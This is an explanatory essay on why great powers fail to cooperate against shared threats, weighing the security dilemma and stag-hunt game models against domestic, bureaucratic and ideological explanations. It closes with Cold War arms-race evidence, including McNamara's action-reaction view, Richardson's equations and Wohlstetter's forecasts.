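# Why states fail to act on global threats: the security dilemma and its rivals in domestic politics, bureaucracy and ideology

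## What is the security dilemma, and which failures is it said to explain?

In international relations, a security dilemma is a situation in which the steps one state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, so that even countries content with things as they are end up as rivals. Scholars have used the concept since 1950 to explain arms races and wars between governments that would have preferred to avoid both. Writers on catastrophic risk now use much the same reasoning to explain why great powers do not jointly control nuclear weapons, engineered disease or advanced artificial intelligence (AI), although each could harm them all.

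Other scholars attribute these failures to arms makers and military services, elections, the procedures for approving treaties, ideology, or a nation's picture of itself. The disagreement matters in practice because the remedy depends on the cause. Inspectors who show each side what the other is doing may be enough to stop two governments from arming out of fear of each other, but they will change very little if a weapons programme survives because a legislature wants the jobs.

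### From anarchy to rivalry

The political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma". *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (Herz, 1950) starts from anarchy, which in this literature means the absence of any authority above states that could enforce agreements between them, rather than chaos. Any group in that position has to worry that others will attack, dominate or annihilate it, so it gathers power. Its neighbours then feel less secure and prepare for the worst. Since nobody ever feels entirely safe, the competition has no natural stopping point. This cycle can arise even when nobody intends aggression, and Herz thought the atomic stand-off of his day was only the extreme form of a very old predicament. The historian Herbert Butterfield reached a similar idea at about the same time but was more pessimistic. *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008)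 recounts that he saw no prospect of statesmen ever overcoming their mutual suspicion.

Anarchy is constant, so it cannot by itself explain why some pairs of states race to arm against each other while most, at any given moment, do not. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) asked "why are we not all dead?" and turned Herz's circle into a theory of when the dilemma is severe and when it hardly matters.

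He contrasts states with a householder, who can put bars on the windows and alarm only burglars. States can seldom protect themselves without also threatening others. Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy of that size could also raid coasts, stop trade and cut off colonies. Between the wars, the British prime minister, Ramsay MacDonald, assured the Japanese that nobody wanted Japan to be insecure. MacDonald may well have meant it, but British ships could threaten Japan whatever Britain intended.

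Jervis adds that the dilemma affects leaders more strongly when they do not understand it. In 1949 Dean Acheson, the US Secretary of State, told a Senate committee that any nation feeling threatened by the new NATO treaty should remember that the guilty flee when no man pursues. A senator agreed and compared the treaty to a law against burglary. By that reasoning, a Soviet objection could only prove Soviet aggression. British leaders made the opposite mistake in the 1930s. With the First World War in mind, they thought Hitler had limited grievances that a fairer settlement would satisfy, and Jervis holds that their policy helped destroy Europe.

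### The basic game

Jervis borrows an example from Rousseau in which a party of hunters can catch a stag if everyone stays at his post. They all prefer stag to rabbit, but if one man runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing, so each hunter stays only if he expects the rest to stay. For two states, restraint is like hunting the stag, and arming is like chasing the rabbit. Jervis gives only the order of preference, so the numbers below are illustrative and follow his order.

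| Payoff to a state | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 4 | 0 |
| State arms | 3 | 2 |

Let *p* be the state's estimate of the chance that its rival will hold back. Holding back is then worth 4*p* + 0(1 − *p*) = 4*p*, and arming is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Holding back is worth more than arming only if 4*p* > 2 + *p*, that is, if *p* is greater than two thirds.

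So a government that prefers mutual restraint to any other outcome, and puts the chance of its rival's restraint at 60 per cent, still does better to arm (2.6 against 2.4). Compared with arming, holding back gains it 1 point if the rival also holds back but loses it 2 if the rival arms. Restraint is therefore the better choice only if the government thinks its rival is more than twice as likely to hold back as to arm.

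The rival is making the same calculation, which includes estimating what the first state expects it to do. Suspicion therefore reinforces itself. Two states that expect restraint from each other will keep getting a payoff of 4 each, while two that expect each other to arm will keep getting 2 and will see every new weapon on the other side as proof that they were right.

Officials have reasoned this way without game theory. Jervis reprints a 1903 British army memorandum about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. Its author compared the outcomes if Britain alone built a line, if Russia alone did, and if both did, but not if neither did, and concluded that Britain should build.

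The prisoner's dilemma looks similar, but trust cannot solve it. Two of the payoffs are swapped, so that arming against a restrained rival is worth 4 and mutual restraint 3. Holding back is now worth 3*p* and arming 2 + 2*p*, so arming is better at every value of *p*. In a single round, a state does best to arm even when it is certain that the rival has disarmed. Cooperation requires something that removes either the ability to defect or the gain from it. Jervis notes that repetition can do some of this, since a state that cheats in an indefinitely repeated game puts later cooperation at risk, and the problem then comes to resemble the stag hunt.

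In the stag hunt, the two-thirds threshold depends on the payoffs. A one-point change in any one payoff can lower it to one half, either by raising the payoff for mutual or lone restraint or by lowering the payoff for mutual or lone arming. If a state that holds back alone faces destruction, so that its payoff is −4 instead of 0, it needs to be about 86 per cent sure that its rival will hold back too. Jervis thinks that this payoff, which represents the harm from trusting wrongly, drives the security dilemma more than any other. Americans disagreed about how great that harm would be when they debated the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme believed that the United States had enough margin to survive a Soviet lead, while supporters believed that a Soviet lead meant near-certain catastrophe.

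Inspection helps because it raises *p*. Splitting one large bargain into many small ones also helps, because a state that trusts wrongly then loses only what it staked on one small bargain before it finds out.

### When the dilemma is mild

Jervis builds his typology on two further conditions, the first of which is the offence-defence balance. Offence has the advantage when destroying the other army and taking its land is easier than protecting one's own. The balance affects arms races through cost. If one state buys 100 units of arms and its rival can restore its own safety with 50 units of defence, the first state can respond with 25, and the purchases shrink until the race ends. If each response has to be larger than the last purchase, the purchases keep growing. The balance also affects crises, because a government that expects war has reason to start it when striking first wins wars.

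Leaders' beliefs about the balance between offence and defence matter more here than the actual balance. Before 1914, Bismarck's quick and easy victories had persuaded Europe's governments that attackers had the advantage, so they armed heavily, sought allies in advance and rushed to mobilise. The war then showed that trenches and machine guns favoured the defender. Jervis argues that if these governments had understood the technology they already had, they could have stayed safely behind their own frontiers.

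The other condition is whether anyone can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. Fixed guns and fortresses cannot occupy a neighbour's territory, so a country that relies on them shows that it is not planning conquest, and one that starts buying something else gives warning. Where the difference is visible, governments can also agree to ban offensive weapons. But most weapons serve both purposes. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles to cover its troops, though such missiles look purely defensive. Jervis concedes this but still thinks that many cases are clearly offensive or defensive.

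Combining the two conditions gives four kinds of world. In the first, attack has the advantage and offensive and defensive arms look alike, so peaceful states must behave like aggressors. Europe before 1914 came close to this. The dilemma is milder if defence has the advantage but the arms still look alike, which Jervis considers the usual condition in history. If attack has the advantage but the two kinds of arms can be told apart, states can show peaceful intentions but must still watch for a sudden assault. The dilemma almost disappears when defence has the advantage and the arms can be told apart.

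No state can defend its cities against nuclear weapons, but any state whose own weapons would survive a first strike can destroy the attacker. Jervis treats this ability to retaliate as equivalent to an advantage for the defence. Missiles on submarines are the clearest case. They cannot be used against other submarines, so neither side needs to match the other's number. This kind of security is also cheap. In 1978 Jervis put the American cost of deterring a direct attack at under one per cent of national product.

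If a secure power to retaliate is enough, the superpowers had little military reason to answer each other's every increase, which is a problem for the view that the nuclear arms race was a textbook security dilemma. Jervis replies that leaders may treat missile numbers as a sign of resolve, or may believe that a limited nuclear war is possible, and that either belief revives the competition. He adds that American policy and statements strongly shape such beliefs. This is a large concession because it moves part of the cause from the weapons to a debate inside one country. In 2001, Jervis doubted that the Cold War as a whole fitted the plain model.

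### Where the explanation stops

A security dilemma in the strict sense needs two states that would both choose mutual restraint if they could be sure of it. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, separates states that expand because they are insecure from "greedy" ones, which want more than security. The political scientist Randall Schweller holds that once a greedy state is present there is no dilemma left, only a threat. Glaser disagrees, since greedy states usually want security as well. But he accepts that greed changes the game. A state that seeks only safety may find, when it faces a greedy rival, that expansion has become useful to it, and its preferences then turn from those of the stag hunt into those of the prisoner's dilemma. (Some of his game-theorist colleagues objected that payoffs should not depend on who the opponent is.)

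The game also treats each state as one player with one set of preferences, but domestic politics can shape those preferences. Jervis writes that even peaceful states will find cooperation especially hard if a military-industrial complex makes arms attractive for their own sake. If contracts and jobs add one point to the payoff for arming in the table, whatever the rival does, arming is worth 4 against a restrained rival and 3 against an armed one. A state that is certain of its rival's restraint is then indifferent between arming and restraint. If they add slightly more than one point, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma, even though the foreign threat has not changed. Ideology matters in a different way, because conquest by a power with alien values is worse than conquest by a similar one, which makes trusting wrongly more frightening.

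### Speaking for a nation, speaking for humanity

Jervis wrote in a footnote that how a country comes to regard one thing as a threat and not another is an important and understudied question. A group of scholars called the Copenhagen School later took it up. They use the term securitization for the process in which somebody presents an issue as a threat to survival and an audience accepts that it calls for extraordinary measures. For example, a president securitizes a foreign technology company by describing it as a danger to the nation and thereby persuading the legislature to grant emergency powers over it. An introduction published by E-International Relations compares such a statement to making a promise or naming a ship, where saying the words performs the act, although an attempt at securitization succeeds only if the audience agrees.

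Macrosecuritization is the same move on behalf of something larger than a state, such as humanity, and it is much harder to achieve. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, explain that their school had concentrated on states and similar groups because these easily cast each other as threats, whereas a speaker at the level of the whole world struggles to find an audience. A president who warns of a foreign enemy has a public, a treasury and an army to address, while humanity as a whole has none of these. Macrosecuritization can still partly succeed. Kristensen and Mortensgaard, in *Exploring the scales of climate change macrosecuritization through the Greenland ice sheet*, find that the planetary framing of climate change has shaped how people see danger in that ice sheet, both in Greenland and far away from it.

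None of this yet explains why some warnings work and others fail. A contributor to the scholars' blog Duck of Minerva complains that securitization describes a process but falls well short of a causal theory. Salter, who studied counter-terrorism programmes, likewise found that the school had no coherent model of failure.

The Canadian scholar Nathan Sears tried to explain why states do so little about the largest threats. Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, had first argued for a security policy that protects humankind from dangers of its own making that could bring down civilisation or end the species. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, count this among the first systematic attempts to connect security studies with existential risk, though they ask in their subtitle whether such a policy would safeguard humanity or globalise power. Sears then gave his explanation for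 states' inaction in a doctoral dissertation, which he defended at the University of Toronto in October 2022, according to a tribute Lecavalier (2023) wrote after Sears's early death.

Sears argues that humanity's security depends on the great powers collectively, because no world body can act for it. Within each power, the view that humanity is in danger and the powers must act jointly competes with the view that the nation is in danger from a rival. Where the national view prevails, the powers compete for advantage in the technology that threatens them all. Macrosecuritization therefore fails when fear of the rival outweighs fear of the shared threat. Sears applied this argument to the attempt to control atomic energy up to 1946, the negotiation of the ban on biological weapons, and AI since 2014.

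The stag hunt makes Sears's claim more precise. Fear of the rival lowers the payoff for holding back alone, which raises the threshold. Fear of the shared threat lowers the payoff for mutual arming, which lowers it. If the payoff for mutual arming falls below that for lone restraint, to −1 for example, restraint is the better choice whatever the rival does. That holds only for states that prefer mutual restraint to gaining a lead. If each would rather have the lead, the game becomes Chicken, and even a terrifying common danger does not guarantee cooperation, because each state dreads mutual arming but waits for the other to hold back.

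Three variables decide, for Sears, which story prevails:

1. how stable the distribution of power among states is;
2. how much power domestic actors have over the audiences that matter within a state, and what those actors want;
3. what political leaders believe about the threats they face.

Of the theory's three factors, only the distribution of power clearly belongs to the international system. The power of domestic actors is a matter of domestic politics, and leaders' beliefs may come from a rival's conduct or just as well from ideology, habit or an agency's briefing. The leading account of why great powers fail to protect humanity therefore already includes much of the domestic explanation it supposedly competes with. This makes it more realistic but also harder to test. If a treaty fails while power is shifting, a ministry is lobbying and a president is suspicious, the theory fits the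 case without identifying which of the three caused the failure.

The explanation also can't take fear of the global threat for granted. *Macrosecuritisation Failure and Technological Lock-in*, a paper that builds on Sears, points out that when nuclear weapons were new, people disagreed about whether they endangered humanity at all. When few people fear the shared threat, even a modest fear of the rival will outweigh that fear.

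Some scholars give the interior of the state a larger part than Sears does. Canter (2024), in *The Department of Defense, Offset Strategies, and the Prioritization of Great-Power Threats*, attributes the Pentagon's turn towards Russia and China between 2014 and 2018 largely to organisational factors. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, argues that nuclear states hold on to their weapons partly because the routine of deterrence gives them a settled sense of themselves. The main rivals to the security dilemma make these claims:

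| Explanation | Why states fail to act together |
|---|---|
| Arms makers and agencies | Firms, military services and ministries gain money, missions and autonomy from weapons programmes and defend them. |
| Threat inflation | Officials, experts or lobbies present a foreign danger as larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence supports. |
| Elections | Politicians avoid costs that voters feel now for benefits that arrive after they have left office. |
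| Ratification | Governments reach a deal with each other, and a minority at home blocks its approval. |
| Ideology | Each side wants its own social system to prevail, so reassurance about weapons does not settle the quarrel. |
| Constructed identity | States have come to define themselves through a rivalry or a weapon and resist giving it up. |

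## How can one tell a domestic cause from fear of a rival?

Almost every weapons programme has a foreign rival to justify it and somebody at home who profits from it, so the presence of either doesn't prove what caused the programme. Von Hagen-Jamar (2017), in *Preparing for War*, observes that the literature on military spending treats foreign threats and domestic institutions as distinct causes.

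### Two meanings of "domestic"

In *Domestic Politics, Foreign Policy, and Theories of International Relations* (1998), the political scientist James Fearon pointed out that scholars mean two different things when they call a cause domestic. Some mean that politics inside a state makes it choose worse than a hypothetical unitary state, which would act as one mind and pursue its interests as well as it could. Others mean that states in the same international position behave differently because of differences in, for example, their institutions or their leaders' aims, which can happen without anyone making a mistake.

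If the generals of every great power talked their governments into buying more missiles than their countries needed, domestic politics would distort policy everywhere, but comparing the powers would reveal no difference between them. If a communist government supported revolutions abroad because it believed in them, and did so shrewdly, its character would explain its policy, but a unitary state with the same aims would do the same.

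Anyone who claims that domestic interests distorted a state's policy needs a benchmark, the policy that would have served the country best. In *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, Glaser asks whether a buildup was the best way for a state to achieve security and protect its other vital interests. If it was, the state had good reason to arm, and evidence that shipyards profited or lobbied does not show otherwise. But strategists disagree about the benchmark. Only those who think a secure ability to retaliate is enough will consider most missiles built after a state has it a waste and look for a domestic cause.

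Testing a claim about a state's character requires comparing that state with others. Jervis (2001), in *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, uses such a comparison against the view that American leaders invented their fear of the Soviet Union to cover their own expansion. If they had, Canadian and West European leaders should have been less alarmed by Soviet behaviour, but apparently they were not. The comparison is imperfect because these allies were not independent of Washington, but it is better evidence than more speeches by American leaders.

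In *The second image reversed*, Gourevitch (1978) says the perfect comparison is between two countries with similar interests in a policy but different political structures. If they adopt the same policy, structure does not matter. Such pairs are rare. For example, the French state managed energy supplies far more actively than the American state did, but France also depended more on foreign oil and had fewer private energy companies. Those differences could explain the policy and even the role of the state. Gourevitch tried the test on the tariffs of Britain, France, Germany and the United States in the late nineteenth century, and concluded that political structures mattered much less than their obvious differences would suggest.

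### What fear should leave in the archives

If the Cold War was a security dilemma, Jervis argues, historians should find private papers showing that leaders feared the other side was aggressive or would become so, not that they hoped to gain something. Leaders should have regretted the conflict, seen their own moves as protecting the status quo, and welcomed ways to stabilise it. They should also have passed up chances to expand unless they thought expansion vital to their safety. Above all, the main obstacle to a settlement should have been the fear that the other side would exploit a concession, rather than the dispute itself. In that case, much of the conflict would have disappeared if each government could have read the other's archives.

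Jervis turns to archives because one can rarely tell a state's motive from its behaviour alone. A state may do the same hostile thing to gain something or to avoid losing it. Even a rejected peace offer proves little, because a frightened government will suspect that the offer is meant to make it lower its guard. He adds that if motives were clear from behaviour, governments would presumably recognise when they were in a security dilemma and try to cope with it.

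The answer can also depend on how far back one traces a motive. Jervis reports that recent scholarship on the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which looks at first like a case of mutual fear, indicates that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had an offensive motive. He wanted missiles in Cuba partly to put pressure on the Western position in West Berlin. But he cared so much about West Berlin largely for defensive reasons, because he wanted to keep nuclear weapons out of West German hands and to prop up East Germany.

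Jervis sets five alternatives beside the security dilemma:

- Soviet leaders sought to expand for ideological reasons, while the United States would have accepted reasonable settlements.
- The United States sought to expand because of its ideology and the needs of its economy, and would have accepted good relations only on terms of American dominance.
- Both powers sought to change the status quo.
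- Forces inside each country drove its policy, such as party conflict in Washington and power struggles in the Soviet Politburo.
- Each power was the only one strong enough to threaten the other, so they were bound to be enemies.

Few people defend the view that both sides were expansionist, and Jervis suspects this is because a story without a sympathetic actor is uncomfortable. He is equally wary of the appeal of the security dilemma, in which nobody is to blame. He also disputes the idea that the two powers were enemies because of their dominant position, arguing that they became dominant partly by choosing to mobilise and recruit allies after they were already hostile.

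Historians can use archives to separate fear from ambition more easily than to separate fear from domestic politics. Those who think internal forces drove the Cold War argue that the insecurity of leaders and factions mattered, rather than that of the country. A general whose budget depends on the threat of enemy bombers may sincerely believe in that threat, and his memorandum will then look much like one from someone with nothing to gain. It helps to know how others who saw the same intelligence interpreted it. Fordham, a political scientist who studies the domestic politics of American defence, notes that even Truman administration officials disagreed about whether to balance the budget or spend more on foreign commitments.

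### When the rulers gain from arming

Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist explanations for war* sets aside, in a footnote, cases where war may be rational for leaders who enjoy its benefits while the population bears the losses. Fearon thought such mechanisms very important in practice, but his article was about states that act as single actors.

The stag hunt from the previous section can show what happens when they don't. Suppose the ruling coalition earns a private benefit of 1.5 from arming, in the form of contracts, budgets or votes, while the country's payoffs stay the same.

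| | Rival holds back | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back (country and coalition) | 4 | 0 |
| State arms, value to the country | 3 | 2 |
| State arms, value to the ruling coalition | 4.5 | 3.5 |

If *p* is again the estimated chance that the rival will hold back, restraint is worth 4*p* to the coalition and arming is worth 4.5*p* + 3.5(1 − *p*) = 3.5 + *p*. Restraint is better for the coalition only if *p* is greater than 7/6, which is impossible because a probability cannot exceed 1. Even a coalition that is certain of its rival's restraint therefore arms, since it gets 4.5 instead of 4, while the country gets 3 instead of 4. This is distortion in Fearon's sense, because a unitary state would hold back whenever *p* was above two thirds.

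Smaller benefits are harder to detect. With a private benefit of *b*, restraint requires *p* to be greater than (2 + *b*)/3, so a benefit of 0.5 raises the threshold from 67 to 83 per cent. A government that is 75 per cent sure of its rival will then arm and can truthfully cite its doubts, but without the benefit those doubts would not have led it to arm. Inspections that raised its confidence to 90 per cent would still stop it from arming. If the benefit is greater than 1, the government will arm however confident it is.

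Reassurance works where fear of a rival is the cause, but fails where a domestic coalition's private benefit is large enough, because a signal from abroad doesn't remove that benefit. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) models how states can reassure each other with costly signals, which are gestures that an untrustworthy state would be reluctant to imitate. These signals work if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. Yoder and Haynes (2020) tested this model in laboratory experiments and report support for it. But each player in a laboratory is a unitary actor by design, so the experiments leave out domestic coalitions.

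Failed reassurance does not prove a domestic cause. Jervis describes a "deep" security dilemma, in which both sides would give up expansion in return for safety, but no available arrangement would make both feel safe. For example, if each side feels secure only with the larger army, no agreement on army size can satisfy both, even if they agree in principle on mutual security.

A domestic cause in one country can also create a real threat to another. Suppose only one of two rival states has a coalition that profits from arms. The other state can see that its rival will arm regardless, so it arms too (2 is better than 0), and its archives fill with records of sincere fear. Something like this happened in Europe. Jervis argues that the Soviet Union kept a larger and more offensive army there than it needed to control its satellites, although its leaders never seriously considered an unprovoked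 all-out attack, at least after 1950. This military posture lasted because few civilian leaders knew much about it and because Leonid Brezhnev and his immediate successors avoided challenging the military. Western governments had to assume the worst, and the United States built up its strategic forces in response.

### Where the predictions differ

Each explanation implies when states will arm or fail to agree, what they will do when a rival holds back, who will benefit, and what a new government will change. Real cases will not fit these theoretical expectations neatly.

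| Explanation | Timing | If the rival shows restraint | Who gains | If the government changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security dilemma | Arming follows the rival's moves or news of them. | Restraint follows once the state is confident enough. | Neither country, compared with mutual restraint. | Little changes while the threat stays the same. |
| Arms makers and agencies | Arming follows budgets, expiring contracts and competition between services. | Programmes continue with a new justification. | Firms, services and the districts that host them. | Little changes, because firms and agencies remain. |
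| Threat inflation | Alarm rises before budget votes or campaigns and outruns the evidence. | Advocates dismiss it or find another danger. | Those whose plans need the alarm. | Policy may shift if new leaders trust other advisers. |
| Elections | Action stalls when voters would feel the cost. | Little changes, because the cost at home is the same. | Incumbents and the groups they spare. | Policy follows the new government's voters. |
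| Ratification | Governments agree, and then the deal fails at home. | A deal is easier to reach, but opponents may still block it. | The minority with the power to block. | Little changes unless the blocking votes do. |
| Ideology | Tension follows revolutions and the spread of either system. | The state reads it as a tactic or a pause. | The cause, in the eyes of its believers. | Much changes if the new leaders drop the doctrine. |
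| Constructed identity | Hostility outlasts the dispute that began it. | The state explains it away. | Those whose standing rests on the rivalry. | Change is slow unless leaders redefine the country's role. |

No single test is enough to tell a domestic cause from fear of a rival. A new president, for example, is likely to change little whether the cause is a security dilemma or an entrenched arms industry. How a state responds to its rival's restraint separates these two better, though it is stronger evidence for fear than against it. A state that relaxes when its rival does was probably afraid, but one that ignores a single gesture may also be afraid and need more reassurance.

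Elections provide more frequent tests. *Domestic politics, international pressure, and the allocation of American cold war military spending* (Fordham, 2002) compared how Republican and Democratic presidents divided the Pentagon's budget. Republicans favoured strategic forces, while Democrats favoured conventional ones. Soviet gains in relative nuclear strength influenced Democrats' decisions about strategic forces but had little or no influence on Republicans' decisions. This suggests that the party in power affected which foreign events influenced spending. Party should not have mattered this much if presidents were only responding to the Soviet Union, but a purely domestic explanation does not account for the Democrats' response to Soviet gains.

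A party label also doesn't reliably indicate a fixed interest. In *The Evolution of Republican and Democratic Positions on Cold War Military Spending*, Fordham finds that Democrats generally supported increases in military spending in the early Cold War and Republicans criticised them, but that the parties appear to have increasingly switched positions after the mid-1960s. A scholar who assumed that Republicans always favoured higher military spending would misread the first two decades.

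### When several causes would each be enough

Jervis allows that the Cold War may have been overdetermined, meaning that any one of several causes could have produced intense hostility without the others. The usual test of imagining one cause removed fails in such a case. Suppose a coalition has the private benefit of 1.5 and also puts the chance of its rival's restraint at only 50 per cent. Without the benefit it still arms, because arming is worth 2.5 and restraint 2. If it keeps the benefit but becomes certain of its rival's restraint, it still arms, because arming is worth 4.5 and restraint 4. It holds back only if both things change. Someone who tried inspections alone would wrongly conclude that fear was not a cause, and someone who tried reforming the arms industry alone would make the same mistake about profit.

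The American rearmament of 1950 shows how hard it can be to separate domestic causes from fear of a rival. The military budget more than tripled in the year that North Korea attacked the South, which fits a response to an external threat. But in the same year, plans for a national health care system disappeared from the agenda and the campaign against radicals intensified. Fordham, in *Building the Cold War Consensus*, connects these events through a political bargain. Rearmament appealed to sectors of the economy with international interests, and the administration won over more domestically minded sectors, which would otherwise have opposed it, by linking it to policies they wanted at home. The attack may explain why the money came in 1950, and the bargain may explain why the coalition behind rearmament held, but the date alone does not favour either explanation.

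Individual officials had mixed motives too. According to Jervis, most American civilians who sought nuclear superiority after the mid-1960s wanted insurance in case of war, stronger deterrence and less criticism at home.

A deeper difficulty, Gourevitch argues, is that foreign pressure helps create the domestic interests that scholars then set against it. His standard example contrasts England with Prussia. The Channel protected England from invasion, so England could rely on a navy. A navy is hard to use against one's own population, which made constitutional government easier. Prussia lay on an open plain. In the seventeenth century its ruler persuaded the Estates, the assembly of privileged groups, to accept a standing army with its own financing under his direct control, and the constant danger of war gave the army and the crown lasting influence. The powerful officer class that an observer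 in 1900 could have blamed for German policy therefore owed much of its power to earlier foreign threats.

Rulers also use foreign rivalries for domestic purposes. Gourevitch notes that in the late 1940s and early 1950s, Americans used the contest with the Soviet Union to justify purges of leftists in unions, universities, government and business. In 1978, when he wrote, the Soviet government was using the same rivalry to control dissidents. A lobby or police agency that grows up this way can outlive the danger that created it. Domestic interests can therefore sustain a rivalry that began in fear.

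For Gourevitch, the international system determines only part of what happens inside a state. Poland was about as exposed as Prussia and faced similar economic forces, but it never built a comparable army or a strong central government, and in the eighteenth century Prussia, Austria and Russia divided it among themselves. Since the outside pressure was much the same, he looks to politics inside the two countries to explain the difference.

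## Did the United States and the Soviet Union arm in response to each other?

In September 1967 Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, gave the best-known statement of the view that the superpowers armed because of each other. He told editors in San Francisco that one side's actions, "or even realistically potential actions", would trigger reactions by the other, whatever either side intended. He called this the "action-reaction phenomenon". Arms Control Wonk (2014), a blog on nuclear policy, reprints the passage.

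Lord Grey, who had been British foreign secretary in 1914, had already concluded after the First World War that every measure one country takes leads to countermeasures by others (Mahnken, Maiolo and Stevenson, *Arms Races in International Politics*, 2016). McNamara applied this idea to a particular weapon, the anti-ballistic missile (ABM), which shoots down incoming warheads.

### Missile shields and multiple warheads

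American strategy rested on being able to absorb a surprise attack and still destroy the attacker's society. In his *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech* (1967), McNamara estimated that 400 American weapons could destroy over a third of the Soviet population and half of Soviet industry. American forces on alert carried more than 2,200. He wanted a margin because he thought planners should assume "a worst plausible case".

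If Soviet planners reasoned the same way, an American shield would look to them like an attempt to take away their power to retaliate. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *McNamara Announces ABM Deployment* (1967), McNamara expected them to answer a heavy shield with enough new missiles to cancel it. He had already made this case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, over lunch at a summit that June, as the National Security Archive (2021) records. (The September speech nevertheless announced a thinner shield against China, a decision that Halperin, in *The Decision to Deploy the ABM*, connects with bureaucratic and domestic politics.)

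Meanwhile, the Soviet Union had begun to build a missile shield around Moscow. The United States responded with the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV, which lets one missile carry several warheads to different targets. More warheads can overwhelm a shield, but they can also destroy more of the rival's missiles in their silos. According to Time's *The ABM*, George Rathjens, a former disarmament official, argued that deploying shields and MIRVs together would upset the balance. The summary of his 1969 Scientific American article, *The Dynamics of the Arms Race*, warned that the result might be less security for both countries.

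A hypothetical example shows why the combination worried him. Suppose two countries each have 1,000 single-warhead missiles in silos, and each warhead has a 70 per cent chance of destroying the silo it attacks. A country that fires its whole force leaves its rival with 300 missiles and itself with none. If the attacker's missiles carry three warheads each, it needs only 667 of them to send two warheads at every silo. The rival is left with about 90 missiles, and the attacker still has 333. The attacker's missile defences might then stop the rival's remaining 90 warheads, even if they could never have stopped 1,000.

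### Richardson's equations

Between the world wars, the British scientist Lewis Richardson had expressed the action-reaction idea in two equations:

dx/dt = *ky* − *ax* + *g*

dy/dt = *lx* − *by* + *h*

Here *x* and *y* are the two states' levels of arms, and the left-hand sides are the rates at which those levels change. The coefficients *k* and *l* measure how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms. The terms *ax* and *by* represent how much each state's existing arms slow its further arming, mainly through their cost. The terms *g* and *h* represent everything that pushes a state to arm regardless of how much its rival has, such as a grievance, an ambition or a lobby.

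*Arms Races* (1980), a research note, observes that the best-known models after Richardson's share his assumption that two nations' actions and reactions can explain an arms race. But the equations can also represent a purely domestic explanation if *k* and *l*, the coefficients for each nation's reaction to the other, are zero.

Arms levels stop changing when the right-hand sides of both equations equal zero, which puts the first state's level at (*ky* + *g*)/*a*. With *a* = *b* = 1 in every case, both states settle at 20 if each reacts to the other with *k* = *l* = 0.5 and *g* = *h* = 10, since 0.5 × 20 + 10 = 20. They also settle at 20 if neither reacts to the other (*k* = *l* = 0) and *g* = *h* = 20, or if only the first state reacts, with *k* = 0.5, *g* = 10, *l* = 0 and *h* = 20.

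| | Level at which both settle | First state's level if the second has no arms | Second state's level if the first has no arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both react | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Neither reacts | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Only the first reacts | 20 | 10 | 20 |

Equal arsenals can't show whether the United States and the Soviet Union armed in response to each other. We could tell only from how one side responded when the other disarmed, and neither superpower disarmed.

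The history of the build-up may not show whether the states reacted to each other either. Suppose both start from zero and react as in the first row. Their levels are always equal, so each state's arms grow at the rate 10 − 0.5*x*. Now suppose that neither reacts, *g* and *h* are 10, and the drag is half as strong (*a* = *b* = 0.5). The rate is again 10 − 0.5*x*. In both cases each side has 7.9 after one year and 12.6 after two, and approaches 20, so a historian could not tell the cases apart even with perfect records of both arsenals.

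Reaction does not always produce a runaway race. In Richardson's model, the arsenals grow without limit only if the reactions are stronger than the drag (*kl* is greater than *ab*). People who argue about the arms race often confuse whether the superpowers responded to each other with whether their responses made the total grow without limit. The superpowers could have responded to each other all along and still settled at a stable level.

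Statistical studies of military budgets face the same difficulty. In *Deterrence and the Arms Race*, Kugler, Organski and Fox (1980) compare the arms-race model with an incremental one, in which each year's budget starts from the last. Agencies and their clients push for more, while competition for limited money keeps the increases small. Two budgets that each grow by 3 per cent a year for purely internal reasons will be perfectly correlated. Kugler and his co-authors think that detailed studies of how both superpowers chose their weapons provide impressive evidence of internal pressure. But because both influences may have been at work, they ask how much each contributed.

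They also argue that evidence against an arms race would be evidence against the theory of nuclear deterrence, which in their reading requires each side to keep adjusting its forces to the other's. This goes too far because, as Jervis argued, a state whose weapons would survive a first strike can deter its rival without matching it. It needs to react only to things that could destroy those weapons or stop them from getting through, and such a reaction may barely change its total budget.

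### Fifty-one forecasts

In *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974), the strategist Albert Wohlstetter attacked a common version of the action-reaction explanation, which held that American officials drove the race by regularly overestimating future Soviet forces and arming against the exaggerated threat. He collected every long-term forecast of Soviet missile and bomber numbers from the Secretary of Defense's annual statements to Congress from 1962 onwards. He could check 51 of them against what the Soviet Union had deployed by mid-1972.

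He preferred these forecasts to intelligence estimates because the secretaries gave precise ranges and used them to justify their programmes. Their highest figures were also supposed to exceed the highest intelligence estimates. Even so, the high end of the range reached the actual Soviet number in only 9 of the 51 cases. The middle of the range exceeded it twice, and the low end never did.

| Soviet weapon | Forecasts | Middle of the forecast as a share of the actual total | Forecast increase as a share of the actual increase |
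|---|---|---|---|
| Intercontinental missiles | 11 | 67% | 33% |
| Submarine-launched missiles | 15 | 74% | 47% |
| Heavy bombers | 14 | 91% | Not calculated |
| Medium bombers | 11 | 77% | Not calculated |

The last column is the stricter test because it excludes missiles that the Soviet Union had already deployed or begun to install when the Americans made their forecast. On average, the actual increase in intercontinental missiles was three times what the secretaries expected.

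Many of the 51 forecasts cover the same weapons in overlapping years, so they are not 51 independent tests. They also begin after the "missile gap", the brief period when Americans did overestimate the number of Soviet intercontinental missiles. Wohlstetter acknowledged that episode and thought officials sometimes guessed too high, sometimes too low and sometimes right. But for most of the 1960s, Americans did not consistently overestimate the number of Soviet missiles and bombers, so consistent overestimation cannot have driven American purchases in those years.

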